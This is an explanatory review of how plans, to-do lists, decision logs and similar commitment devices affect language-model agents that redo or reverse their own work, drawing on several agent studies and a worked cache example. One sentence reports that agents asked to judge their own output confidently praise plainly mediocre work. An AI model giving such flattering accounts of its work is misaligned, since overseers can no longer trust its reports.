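# Plans, task lists and other commitment devices for language-model agents

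## Why do agents undo their own work, and what could hold them to a decision?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by using tools. The model outputs a request, such as to read a file, search the web or run a command. Other software carries it out and returns the result, which the model reads before making its next request. A task can take hundreds of these requests, and over a run that long agents sometimes redo finished work, or delete code they wrote earlier and then write it back. Developers have tried to prevent this with written plans, records of past decisions, software that detects loops, notes on earlier failures, and rules against reopening finished steps. These are all commitment devices, a term from the study of human choice for anything that makes going back on a decision less likely, more burdensome or impossible. Their drawback is that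 they also make bad decisions harder to reverse.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the cycle runs in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software around the model, known as the scaffold or harness, assembles a prompt from instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. If the model responds with a tool call, the scaffold runs the tool, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The cycle ends when the model responds with a message to the user and no tool call.

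A model's context is the text it can read when it chooses its next action. Each step adds the action and its result to the context, so if *c*ₜ is the context at step *t*, *a*ₜ the action and *o*ₜ the result, the next context is *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ). Files on the computer also persist between steps, but when the model chooses an action, it can use only the information about them that is in its context. Codex keeps its requests to the model stateless, meaning that each request contains the full history and doesn't rely on a stored record of the previous one.

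The model makes a new choice at each step, with a record of its earlier actions in its input. Codex even passes back the model's earlier reasoning in encrypted form. But an earlier decision affects later choices only through the text that records it, which the model processes again at every step along with the rest of its input.

The context also has a maximum length. When a conversation passes a set threshold, Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute, a step called compaction. An early version used a summary written by the model. The current version returns a list of items, one of them encrypted, so a user cannot check which reasons remain.

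### A cache added, removed and added again

Suppose an agent has two hours to improve a program that displays a sales report. The report must load in under 200 milliseconds, and the program's existing tests must pass. The agent measures a load time of 480 milliseconds and adds a cache, which stores the computed totals so the program doesn't have to compute them again. It then runs the tests, and one fails because the cache still returns the old total after someone records a new sale. The agent removes the cache and the test passes. Some steps later, it rereads the speed target, measures 480 milliseconds again, and adds the same cache.

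| Change | Minutes | Running total | Load time | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the cache | 12 | 12 | 90 ms | one fails |
| Remove the cache | 6 | 18 | 480 ms | all pass |
| Add the cache again | 12 | 30 | 90 ms | one fails |

After 30 minutes the code is exactly what it was after 12, so the agent has wasted 18 minutes. Repeating this cycle six times uses up the two hours (12 + 6 × 18 = 120). The agent could instead have kept the cache and cleared it whenever someone recorded a sale. If that fix took ten minutes, the code would have met both requirements by minute 22.

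This behaviour resembles the one described in the money-pump argument, which Gustafsson (2022) sets out at length. A person with circular preferences trades from one option to the next, pays a little to get back to the first, and ends up with the original option and less money. The agent loses time instead of money, and no trader gains from it. The resemblance is loose because the person ranks at least three options in a circle, while the agent ranks two and reverses their order depending on which requirement it is considering.

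### What counts as self-undoing

Several behaviours look similar in a log. Repetition is trying the same thing again after it has failed. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) records an extreme case in which an agent running the small model Devstral issued 183 replacement commands on one file, none of which worked, until it hit its spending limit. Re-execution is running a step again after it has succeeded, as when an agent measures the load time twice with no change to the code in between. Reversal is undoing an earlier choice, which happens twice in the cache example.

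Those two reversals are not equally bad. The failing test told the agent something it had not known, so taking the cache out was a justified revision, if a clumsy one. Putting the same cache back answered to nothing new, because the speed target had been in the task from the start. Only the second is self-undoing, which means spending effort to cancel or duplicate one's own earlier work when no new information justifies it. (A model that repeats the same words over and over within a single reply has a different fault, one in how it generates text.)

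The distinction makes self-undoing hard to count. Liu and colleagues analysed 4,000 runs in which two scaffolds, each paired with four models from 2025 or earlier, tried to fix 500 real software bugs. They found that "EditReversion", their term for a successful edit that the agent later reverts, was more common in runs that failed to fix the bug. But in their own example, the agent edits a file at step 14, sees tests fail at the next two steps, and restores the original at step 17, as a sensible programmer might. The correlation could also arise because hard bugs cause both reversions and failures. Repeating earlier steps is not always a bad sign either. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed more bugs than the other three models, yet showed more of the wasteful patterns in its search for the faulty code.

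*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) instead scores each edit by whether it brings the code closer to a reference or takes it further away. This measure would not isolate self-undoing either, because an agent can move away from the reference by writing bad new code and towards it by deleting its own mistake. Neither study gives a rate for the kind of self-undoing in the cache example.

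### Three causes

The simplest cause is lost information. Suppose compaction happens just after the agent removes the cache, leaving a summary that the load time is 480 milliseconds, the target is 200, and all tests pass. The summary is accurate, but it omits that the agent tried a cache and why it failed, so a model that reads it will reasonably add one again. Only an observer who can see the whole run can spot the mistake.

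Missing information can't be the full explanation, though, because agents also make mistakes when they have the relevant facts. Their judgement can shift with what is in their context. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a paper on small models that repeat a call they have just seen fail, prints one task in full. Under three ways of handling the failed call, the model wrote the identical call six times. When the scaffold banned that exact call, the model wrote it again with extra text added, including fragments of the error message. With an added instruction, it tried four distinct calls, all of them wrong. The task was chosen because it had the most repeats, so it illustrates the behaviour but doesn't show how common it is, and larger models may well do better. In the cache example, the agent may similarly be giving too much weight to the latest tool result, so that correctness seems decisive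 after a failing test and speed seems decisive after a slow measurement.

People do something similar with rewards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes experiments in which subjects prefer a large late reward to a small early one while both are far off, then switch when the small one is near. Nearness in the context may affect an agent's choices as nearness in time affects people's, but this is an analogy, and no experiment here establishes it.

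The remaining cause is conflict among the criteria. The encyclopedia gives the example of Jay, who must choose among a stimulating job with low pay, a dull one with high pay, and one in between. He takes the more stimulating job when the pay gap is small and the better-paid one when it is large. Each comparison makes sense, but together they form a circle in which he prefers the stimulating job to the middle one, the middle one to the dull one, and the dull one to the stimulating one.

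John Broome's version of the story of Abraham is closer still to the cache example. Obeying God and saving Isaac are such different values that neither outweighs the other, so Abraham could defensibly set out for the mountain or turn back at its foot. Yet turning back is plainly worse than never having set out, because the journey has already damaged the trust between father and son. Milliseconds and passing tests likewise have no common measure unless the user supplies one. An agent with a perfect memory of its changes to the cache could still find a defensible reason to make another.

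### Where the remedies act

The encyclopedia's examples of human commitment devices range from mild to severe. One saver promises a friend to put money aside each month, another joins a pension scheme that charges a penalty for early withdrawal, and Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he cannot steer towards the Sirens. Remedies for agents cover the same range, but the developer usually imposes them, not the agent. A note in the context makes the model less likely to depart from a decision, though it can still ignore the note. A scaffold can make departure impossible by refusing the action.

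| Remedy | Where it acts in the loop | In the cache example |
|---|---|---|
| Stored plan: intended steps kept where later steps can read them; with a status for each item, a to-do list | In the context, before the model chooses | "Keep the cache, clear it on each sale" stands beside the failing test |
| Decision log: choices made, ideally with reasons and rejected alternatives | In the context, before the model chooses | "Removed the cache: it returned old totals" |
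| Loop detector: code or a second model that looks for recurring actions or states | After the action, on the record of the run | Matches the restored cache to an earlier version and interrupts |
| Reflection memory: lessons from earlier attempts | The agent writes it after one attempt and reads it in the next | The next attempt opens with a warning about old totals |
| Closure rule: a finished step may reopen only under stated conditions | Between the model's choice and its execution, if the scaffold enforces it | Blocks the second addition unless a new result supports it |

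Some commitment devices are already common. Codex, for instance, gives the model a tool for updating a task plan, and most frameworks for building agents offer a cruder device, a cap on the number of steps. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,549 code repositories for agents that could loop indefinitely because no effective limit covered the loop, and confirmed 68 such faults in 47 projects. They excluded runs that make no progress for reasons the source code does not reveal, which rules out cases like the cache loop. A cap would stop the agent from adding and removing the cache forever, but whether the cache ended up in or out would depend on when the agent reached the cap.

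### Why a limited reasoner might hold to a plan

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) makes a case for sticking to decisions, based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intentions. For Bratman, an intention is a commitment that shapes later thinking, not just a strong desire. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting works out how to get there, stops considering options that would make attendance impossible, and plans the rest of the day around the meeting. Commitments like this reduce how much an agent has to think, which matters because thinking takes time and the world can change in the meantime. An agent that constantly reconsidered its plans would lose this benefit.

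Their proposed design therefore has a filter, which discards options that conflict with existing plans, and an override, which lets certain conflicting options through for proper consideration. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, distinguishes reconsidering from revising. An agent reconsiders a decision when it reopens the question, and revises it only if the answer changes. One revision can require others. For example, someone who drops a trip to New York for a concert at home must also cancel the hotel. Cariani also stresses that the override has to take much less computation than full deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate about everything.

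That last point raises a doubt about whether the argument applies to language-model agents, since the scaffold calls the model for a fresh choice at every step whether or not a plan exists. The saving has to come from elsewhere, probably from not undoing finished work. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) include this kind of loss in *Learning When to Plan*. Besides the computation and delay involved in generating a new plan, they count an "instability cost", the backtracking and wavering between subgoals that frequent replanning can cause. They treat it as a concept and do not compute it, using backtracking in a graph-search game as a proxy.

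A rule about when to reconsider can fail by reopening a good decision or by keeping a bad one. Bratman and colleagues illustrate both failures with a repair robot, Rosie, which arrives with a new picture tube to fix a dead screen. If someone has turned the contrast down, reconsidering is immediately worthwhile. If the old tube is repairable, Rosie may spend more time comparing repair with replacement than the slightly better choice saves. If a better spare tube is nearby and the comparison would be quick, it is a mistake to go ahead without reconsidering. They call the robot cautious when it reconsiders and bold when it does not. They argue that no design can always avoid both errors, and that adjusting the rule to prevent one makes the other more likely.

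The caching example involves the same tradeoff. A rule that made the caching decision final at minute 12 would have prevented every later reversal, but it could also have left the program showing wrong totals. The same rule would have done no harm at minute 22, when the repair was in place and both requirements were met.

Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice makes a stronger claim than Bratman's. His *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) concedes that people whose preferences break certain standard axioms typically get into trouble if they take whatever looks best at each moment. A resolute chooser instead adopts a good plan and carries it out, even if a departure looks as good or better when the time comes. According to the chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, he defends this on the grounds that coordination over time saves scarce resources that the person values both when planning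 and when acting. The argument fits the cache well, because the agent can use those 18 minutes at every point in the run.

Not everyone accepts resolute choice. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, they intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm, and the money arrives tomorrow morning, whether or not they later drink. McClennen's view implies that drinking is rational for someone who did well to form the plan, which many philosophers find absurd. Gustafsson devotes a chapter to arguing against resolute choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another objection, from Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman, who doubt that the plan itself is what matters. Someone who takes a break from an important memo to browse the web has to stop in time to finish it,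 but it hardly matters whether they planned when to stop. On their view, the agent with the cache needs to settle on a design that works before the two hours are up, and a written commitment is only one way to get it to do so.

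## Does a written plan or to-do list keep an agent on course?

The simplest way to hold an agent to a decision is to write the decision where the model will read it again. For the cache example, a to-do list might have three items: store the computed totals, clear them whenever someone records a sale, and rerun the tests. The model can write this list without help, and the list is meant to remind it of these steps later, when file contents and test output have filled the context and the model has to choose its fortieth action.

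### How a plan stays in view

A to-do tool does very little. *CP-Agent* (Szeider, 2025) describes one called todo_write, used by an agent that turns puzzles in ordinary language into programs. Calling it changes only the text that the model reads at the next step. The model submits the whole list with each call, and every item has an identifier, a description, a priority and a status. Only one item can be in progress at a time. CP-Agent has no tool for reading the list back, because it never compacts its history and every earlier version of the list is still in the context.

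A plan's position in that text matters too. A plan in the opening instructions may stay in the context for the whole run, but text keeps accumulating after it. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, point out that such a plan is only advisory and competes with a growing record of thoughts, file contents and error messages. Language models also tend to use material in the middle of a long input less well.

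A typical task for Manus, a general-purpose agent, takes about 50 tool calls, enough for the model to lose track of its goals (Ji, 2025, *Context Engineering for AI Agents*). The agent therefore kept a to-do list in a file called todo.md and rewrote it as it worked, ticking off finished items. Each rewrite put the goals back at the end of the context. Without the rewrites, dozens of actions and results would separate the original plan from the model's latest step. Ji draws this lesson from practice and does not compare runs with and without the list.

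Adding a new copy is cheaper than correcting the old one. Model providers charge less for the opening part of a prompt if it hasn't changed, because they can reuse earlier computation. Ji gives the price for Claude Sonnet as $0.30 per million reused tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) and $3 per million new ones. Changing one token near the start of the prompt cancels the discount for everything after it, so new copies are added at the end and accumulate there.

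Like rewriting a to-do list, a periodic reminder puts the plan back at the end of the context. The scaffold inserts the reminder, so a distracted model can't skip it. But the reminder only repeats the existing items, whereas rewriting the list gives the model a chance to change them.

Neither method helps if the plan disappears from the context. Compaction may shorten it to a phrase, and a new session starts with no record of the last one. Developers avoid this by keeping the plan in a file. *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a scaffold that spreads a large project over many sessions. In the first session, an agent sets up the files that later agents will need. Each later agent starts with an empty context, makes some progress and leaves an update for the next. It learns the project's status from a progress file, claude-progress.txt,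 and from Git, a program that records successive versions of the code.

According to notes on a conference talk from AI Engineer (2026) about the same design, the features to be built are listed in a separate file, with a flag beside each one to record whether it passes its tests. Test results are a more reliable basis for calling a feature finished than the model's own opinion. In an account of later work on long-running agents, Anthropic reports that agents asked to judge their own output tend to praise it confidently even when it is plainly mediocre.

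The files also let Anthropic's scaffold clear the context completely instead of compacting it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it treated as its context limit, and compaction didn't stop this. The scaffold therefore discarded the old context and started a new agent with a handoff file. The new agent has plenty of room in its context, but it has only the information it can find in the files. If the handoff leaves out the failed cache, the new agent may well add it again, as it might after compaction.

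### Developers who cut back their plans

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, launched with a tool called TodoWrite because its developers had concluded that the model needed a list to stay on track. The model wrote its tasks at the start and checked them off as it worked, while the user watched. According to Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent*, published in April 2026, Claude often forgot what it had to do even with the list, so the developers added a reminder every five turns. Better models would stick to the list even after realising they needed a different approach, because the reminders made them think they had to.

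It also wasn't clear how several agents could coordinate through one to-do list, and Claude Opus 4.5 was much better than earlier models at using subagents, which are helper agents with their own contexts. Anthropic replaced TodoWrite with a set of Task tools. Tasks can depend on one another, subagents can share updates through them, and the model can alter or delete them. The list now served mainly to help agents communicate with each other.

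Since version 2.1.268 of Claude Code, even the Task tools have been off by default on newer models. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, only Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models still get them automatically, because newer models keep track of multi-step work without a written list. Anthropic recommends turning the tools on only for software that reads the list, for example to show the user progress.

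Anthropic gives no figures for any of this. Its decisions are good evidence that the company no longer thinks the list is worth having on its newest models, but weaker evidence about how the models behave, since outsiders cannot tell how often the reminders misled a model or whether the newest models redo more work without a list than with one.

Manus also gave up its to-do list. Ji had recommended todo.md in July 2025, but that December *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Schmid, 2025) reported on a webinar in which Ji described how Manus had changed. Constantly rewriting the list had used about 30% of the tokens in early versions, so Manus switched to a planning subagent, which returns a plan that the scaffold adds to the context only when the agent needs it. The 30% figure is second-hand, and it is a share of tokens, not of actions.

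Anthropic's scaffold for long-running projects kept its planner after some other parts were removed. In the version built for Claude Opus 4.5, the planner turned a short request into a full specification, and a second agent built one feature at a time in stages called sprints. Before each sprint, this agent and an evaluator agreed in writing on the criteria for completing it, and one sprint had 27. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the developer removed the sprints because the model seemed able to manage without them. He kept the planner because without it the building agent started work before specifying anything and produced an application with fewer features.

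The evidence for this scaffold is thin. In one comparison, Anthropic used the full scaffold and a single agent to build a program for making retro video games. The scaffold produced a game that worked and the single agent produced one that didn't respond to input, but the scaffold cost more than 20 times as much. The scaffold also included an evaluator that tested the running program and reported bugs, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the plan.

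### Removing, spoiling and repeating a plan

Liu and colleagues tested plans under more controlled conditions. They used SWE-agent, a scaffold in which a model fixes reported bugs in real software. Its normal instructions contain a four-phase plan: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch with tests. They collected 21,120 runs by four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small) under eight versions of this plan. Most runs were on 497 bugs from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark.

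| Version of the plan | Effect on bugs fixed, compared with the standard plan |
|---|---|
| Standard: navigate, reproduce, patch, validate | (baseline) |
| No plan | Fell for all four models, most of all for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Reproduction left out | Fell for all four models |
| Validation left out | Fell sharply for GPT-5 mini, slightly for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests run at the start and end | Fell slightly for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, more for the DeepSeek models |
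| Summary of changes added at the end | Hardly changed, except for a large fall for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patch moved before reproduction | Hardly changed for DeepSeek-V3, fell moderately for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | Rose across the models |

To measure how closely an agent followed its plan, Liu and colleagues assigned each action to a phase and calculated three fractions. Coverage is the share of the planned phases that occurred at all. Order is the largest number of phases that first occurred in the planned sequence, divided by the number of planned phases. Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by that number plus any unplanned phases the agent added. The compliance score is their geometric mean:

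compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

An agent that navigates, patches and submits scores 2/4 for coverage, 2/4 for order and 1 for fidelity, or about 0.63 overall. An agent that completes all four phases but writes its test before looking at the code scores 3/4 for order and about 0.91 overall.

Only some models followed the plan more closely in runs where they fixed the bug. Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 did (p = 0.00001 and p = 0.032), while DeepSeek-V3 showed no clear difference. GPT-5 mini followed the plan less closely when it fixed the bug, though not significantly, because it often skipped reproducing easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Any correlation between compliance and success therefore mixes the effect of the plan with the difficulty of the bug.

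Removing the plan gives better evidence. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small did only slightly worse without it, and their runs still went through most of the standard phases, presumably because they had learned the routine in training. The two DeepSeek models declined more. DeepSeek-R1 declined the most, even though it had followed the plan least closely when it had one. Without a plan, both models tended to find some relevant code, patch it and stop. The plan seems to have helped them mainly by keeping them from finishing too early, which is a different fault from undoing finished work.

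Liu and colleagues conclude that a bad plan does more harm than no plan. The results for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small support this. Both models reproduced bugs more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out only the reproduction phase, possibly because the omission implied that the step was unnecessary. DeepSeek-R1's results are weaker support. When the plan left out reproduction, it produced malformed tool calls in 349 cases until the scaffold stopped the run. But it did the same in 413 cases when the researchers merely added a request for a closing summary. It seems more likely that the model broke down because its instructions changed than because the plan was bad.

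Each model also fixed some bugs only when it had no plan (34 for GPT-5 mini, 28 for Devstral-small, 23 for DeepSeek-V3 and 11 for DeepSeek-R1). Much of this was luck, since an agent can fix a bug in one run and fail in the next. The researchers repeated the standard condition three times and kept only the bugs with consistent outcomes, which reduced the numbers to 4, 16, 4 and 7. In the cases they inspected, the plan had led the model to write a test meant to reproduce the bug. The test was wrong, and the model kept patching the code and failing the test. With no plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. The researchers suspect the models may have seen some of these solutions in training.

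Reminders improved results, and the improvement held for the bugs with consistent outcomes, but the reason is less clear. Only DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely when the scaffold repeated it. The other models fixed more bugs with about the same compliance. Liu and colleagues think the reminders brought the models back from distractions such as exploring unrelated directories. This could leave the compliance score unchanged, because the score depends on which phases occur and the order in which they first appear, not on the time wasted between them.

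The researchers also tested the models on harder bugs from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark less likely to overlap with the models' training data. Compliance was 13% lower on average. They used only 31 bugs, chosen because at least one model could fix them under the standard plan. This selection favors the standard plan over the other seven versions.

### Lists the model writes and plans it must follow

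SWE-agent's plan comes from its developers, but Szeider tested a to-do list that the model writes and updates itself. His agent, CP-Agent, does constraint programming, in which the programmer states the conditions a solution must meet and a solver searches for one. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and no to-do list, CP-Agent solved all 101 problems in its benchmark, so a list could not have raised its score. Szeider therefore tested the list with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, running 20 easy and 20 hard problems three times each, with and without the list tool, todo_write.

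On the easy problems, successful runs went from 59 to 60 out of 60. The average number of tokens nearly tripled, from 15,000 to 44,000, and the average time rose from 18 to 38 seconds. On the hard problems, successful runs fell from 52 to 45 out of 60.

That net loss of seven comes from eleven successes lost and four gained. Three problems went from three successes to none: one about crews, one about a basketball schedule, and the old puzzle in which a farmer ferries a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. Two others lost one success each. The agent gained four successes across three problems that it had mostly or always failed. With five problems getting worse and three getting better, the overall harm could easily be chance. The extra cost on easy problems is much clearer.

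Szeider thinks the work of tracking tasks sometimes distracts the agent. The token counts suggest that the failures had more than one cause. On the basketball schedule, the average run used 752,000 tokens without the list and 181,000 with it, so the agent with a list stopped much sooner. On the river puzzle, the list raised token use from 62,000 to 286,000, and the agent still failed. A list is also unlikely to help much in CP-Agent, because most runs last only a minute or two and the scaffold never compacts the context, so the agent can't lose the information that a list would preserve.

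A model can ignore a to-do list. Mahmud, Dhurubo and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Thought and Action*, removed that freedom in a scaffold for controlling robots. Their MetaTool has the model write out a sequence of tool calls before it acts, and stores the sequence for the rest of the task. If *P* is the plan, *s*ₜ the situation at step *t* and *A*ₚ(*t*) the tool that the plan specifies for that step, then

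π(*a* | *s*ₜ, *P*) = 0 for every action *a* outside *A*ₚ(*t*)

where π is the probability of choosing an action. In other words, the agent can only do what comes next in the plan unless it explicitly replans.

The researchers compared four versions in simulation. The robot had to answer a question about a building, lead someone to a laboratory the person had described, and return to a landmark it had seen earlier. Each model attempted each task 20 times per version, so every row covers 60 attempts per model.

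| Version | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | Kimi-K2 | Total (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, no plan | 36 | 25 | 34 | 42 | 137 |
| Plan written but not stored | 49 | 31 | 38 | 45 | 163 |
| Plan stored but not enforced | 51 | 33 | 44 | 48 | 176 |
| Plan stored and enforced | 50 | 43 | 49 | 51 | 193 |

Having the model write a plan added 26 successes, storing the plan added 13, and enforcing it added 17. Writing the plan accounts for two-thirds of the improvement (26 of 39) that Mahmud and colleagues attribute to storage when they compare the version without a plan to the version with a stored plan. Enforcement helped GPT-OSS-20B most and did nothing for GPT-4o.

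The researchers ran only 20 attempts per combination, so they treat these results as indicative and don't claim statistical significance. Some of their percentages also disagree with their counts (17 out of 20 appears as 80%, for instance), so the totals above use the counts. The tasks also suit enforcement unusually well, because the tools a robot needs to guide someone to a laboratory are often predictable before it sets off, whereas a programmer seldom knows what a repair will involve before reading the code.

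### Following a plan without doing better

An agent can follow a plan closely and gain nothing from it. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) gave agents customer-service and office tasks in which two records were both worth reading, in either order. One plan put record A first, a matching plan put record B first, and a third condition had no plan.

On the retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna chose A in 90.89% of runs with the A-first plan, 84.90% with no plan, and 0.26% with the B-first plan. Replacing the A-first plan with the B-first plan therefore lowered the rate by almost 91 percentage points, while deleting it lowered the rate by only about 6, because the model already preferred A. Someone who tested only deletion might wrongly conclude that the model pays little attention to plans, a mistake Li and colleagues call the default trap.

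Even the preference for A could be due to the order of the records. In a further test, A was the first record in the customer's list and B the last. With no plan, Luna chose A in 96.7% of retail runs, but it never chose A when the researchers reversed the list.

In the SWE-agent results, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small did only slightly worse without their plan. They could still have been following it when it was available, since the plan may have listed roughly the steps they would have taken anyway.

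Li and colleagues then had three models carry out 40 tasks from start to finish. Each model attempted each task three times with each plan and three times without one, for a total of 1,080 runs. Having a plan changed the success rate by between −19.4 and +8.3 percentage points, depending on the plan, the model and the type of task. On the retail and airline tasks, every confidence interval for this change included zero. Luna completed 80.0% of the retail tasks without a plan, 77.8% with the A-first plan and 75.6% with the B-first plan. Gemini 3.8 Flash used about 50% more tokens on airline tasks when it had a plan, but its success rate stayed close to 31%.

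An agent gains little by reading a particular record first if both are useful and the order is harmless, so the missing benefit isn't very surprising. The experiment also measured only an early choice, while the plan was still in the context. It shows that recent models do what a plan asks when they have just read it. It didn't test whether they still do so after a long run, which is what rewriting and reminders are supposed to ensure.

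### Why reminders helped one agent and hindered another

When Liu and colleagues repeated the plan to SWE-agent every five steps, it fixed more bugs. Anthropic's reminders came on nearly the same schedule, every five turns, but newer Claude models kept following lists they should have changed. At least three differences between the two cases could explain the different results.

The SWE-agent study used weaker models than the ones Anthropic found were limited by reminders. A reminder helps a model that tends to lose track of its task. If the model hasn't lost track, the reminder adds no information, but the model may still treat it as an instruction to carry on as before. GPT-4o's results with MetaTool fit this explanation, since enforcement didn't help it but did help the smaller open models.

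The plans also came from different sources. Software developers have long used the four phases in SWE-agent's plan. In Claude Code, the model writes its own to-do list, often before it has read much of the code, so the list may be wrong, and repeating a bad list makes it more influential. But a model's own plan at least fits how it tends to work. Liu and colleagues found that adding phases a model wouldn't normally include helped little and sometimes did harm.

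Finally, the plans differed in how specific they were. "Reproduce the bug" is good advice for most bugs, whatever the agent discovers, but "add a cache" can turn out to be wrong at the next test. In the cache example, the agent has removed the cache by minute 18 and the report is slow again. A reminder that still listed "add a cache" as unfinished would push the agent towards restoring the faulty version, while a reminder to patch the code and validate the patch would leave it free to try any solution.

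No experiment separates these explanations. The SWE-agent study combined weaker models with a general plan from experienced developers, while Claude Code combined stronger models with specific lists the models wrote themselves. Specificity looks like the most important difference, because Anthropic's scaffold for long projects kept its planner even for Opus 4.6. The developer had told the planner to cover only the product and the high-level design, fearing that a mistaken technical detail would spread through all the later work. Szeider's experience also supports this, since his agent did at least as well with fewer than 50 lines of guidance as with about 800.

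### Success and self-undoing

None of this shows that plans make agents undo less of their own work. A plan can help an agent fix more bugs, for instance by reminding it to test a patch before submitting it, even if the agent still undoes just as much.

Liu and colleagues' compliance score is based only on the first time each phase occurs, so it misses self-undoing. An agent can patch the code, test it, remove the patch and put it back, and still score a perfect 1. The researchers also counted loops, in which an agent returns to an earlier action. Loops correlated only very weakly with compliance, and if anything, agents that followed the plan more closely looped slightly more. Neither measure distinguishes a justified return from a wasted one. In the runs where every patch failed a faulty test, the plan seems to have started the cycle.

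Mahmud and colleagues' trials on a physical robot come closest to a direct measurement. Repeated tool calls made up 19.0% of all calls with the original scaffold and 6.1% with MetaTool, and failed or invalid calls fell from 21.7% to 8.1%. The comparison can't separate the effect of the plan from that of its enforcement, and a scaffold that permits only planned calls will prevent most repeats almost automatically. Some of the repeats may also have been sensible, since a robot may need to look again after something has moved. Counting repeated calls measures re-execution at best, not reversals.

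A to-do list could easily fail to prevent a needless reversal. Suppose an agent adds a cache to speed up a report, then removes it. An accurate list still shows "make the report load in under 200 milliseconds" as unfinished. That item will keep the agent working on the right problem, but nothing in it would stop the agent from trying the same cache again.

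## Does recording decisions and their reasons prevent needless reversals?

A decision log, unlike a to-do list, can show an agent that it has already tried a cache and that the totals came out wrong, but only if the log records the agent's reasons as well as its actions.

Most software projects already keep a detailed record of what happened. In Git, an agent may be able to look up that it added a cache at minute 12 and removed it at minute 18. But that history gives the agent no reason not to add the cache again unless it also includes the reason for the removal, such as "the cache returned old totals after a sale".

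### What goes into an entry

For long programming tasks, OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* recommends an "ExecPlan", a design document detailed enough that an agent with no memory of earlier work could continue from it alone. The agent must keep a log in it of each decision, with the rationale, date and author. If the agent changes course, it must record why. Unexpected bugs and performance results go in a separate section, with brief evidence such as test output.

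OpenAI's format has no field for rejected options, or for the conditions under which the agent should reopen a decision. An entry for the cache example could include both:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Choice | Keep the totals in a cache and clear it whenever someone records a sale |
| Reason | The report must load in under 200 ms and show current totals |
| Rejected options | No cache: too slow. A cache that is never cleared: shows old totals |
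| Evidence | 480 ms without the cache, 90 ms with it; one test failed when nothing cleared the cache |
| Reopen if | A test still finds an old total, the load time rises above 200 ms, or the user changes a requirement |

The entry for a rejected option should name the exact version that failed, so that it rules out only that version. "Caching: rejected" would stop the agent from restoring the faulty cache, but it would also discourage the ten-minute repair that meets both requirements. The last field gives the model something to check before it reverses the decision.

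Human programmers keep similar notes, called architecture decision records. Each is a short document, usually about one decision, that describes the situation, the choice and its consequences. When a team changes its mind, it normally keeps the old record and marks it as superseded, so that people who join later can see what the team tried and why it chose something else.

OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes recording decisions specifically to keep the model from reversing them. GPT-5.3-Codex spent about 25 hours building a design tool and wrote about 30,000 lines of code. Its plan file had a section for "Decision notes to avoid oscillation", and a status file listed decisions with their reasons. The developer reports that the model stayed on task. But this was a single run with no comparison, and the model also had a fixed specification, tests after every milestone and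 a rule to repair failures before moving on, any of which could explain the result.

Logs also go out of date. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes an OpenAI product with about a million lines of code, all written by Codex, that stores plans and decision logs alongside the code. The team first put its general guidance in one large file, but it filled up with old rules, and agents couldn't tell which ones still applied. The team replaced the file with an index of about 100 lines that points to separate documents, and an agent now regularly checks for documents that no longer match the code. Decision logs probably need the same maintenance, since an outdated reason can lead agents to keep a decision that no longer makes sense.

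### Withdrawing only what rests on a mistake

Computer scientists developed a stricter way of recording reasons in the 1970s. In 1977, Richard Stallman and Gerald Sussman described a program for analysing electrical circuits that stored a justification for each conclusion. When the program reached a contradiction, it followed the justifications back to the assumptions responsible and changed one of them. This method is called dependency-directed backtracking, whereas ordinary backtracking undoes the most recent choice first, even if that choice had nothing to do with the problem. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system (1979) turned this record-keeping into a general tool that tracks which beliefs still have support as assumptions change.

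The cache example needs only four nodes:

| Node | Rests on |
|---|---|
| A. The totals do not change while the program runs | Assumption |
| B. Without a cache, the report misses its speed target | Measurement |
| C. Store the totals in a cache | B |
| D. Never clear the cache | A and C |

The failing test shows that A is false. D rests on A, so the system withdraws D. It keeps B and C, which don't rest on A, and the only open question is when to clear the cache. By removing the whole cache, the agent in the example gave up C because D was wrong. If the user had instead relaxed the speed target to 500 milliseconds, B would have failed, and the system would have withdrawn C and D but kept A.

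The system keeps beliefs it has withdrawn, so if an assumption turns out to be true after all, it can restore the conclusions that rested on it without working them out again. Stallman and Sussman's program also recorded which combinations of assumptions had led to contradictions, so that it wouldn't try them again. The agent would similarly record a cache that nothing ever clears as a combination to avoid.

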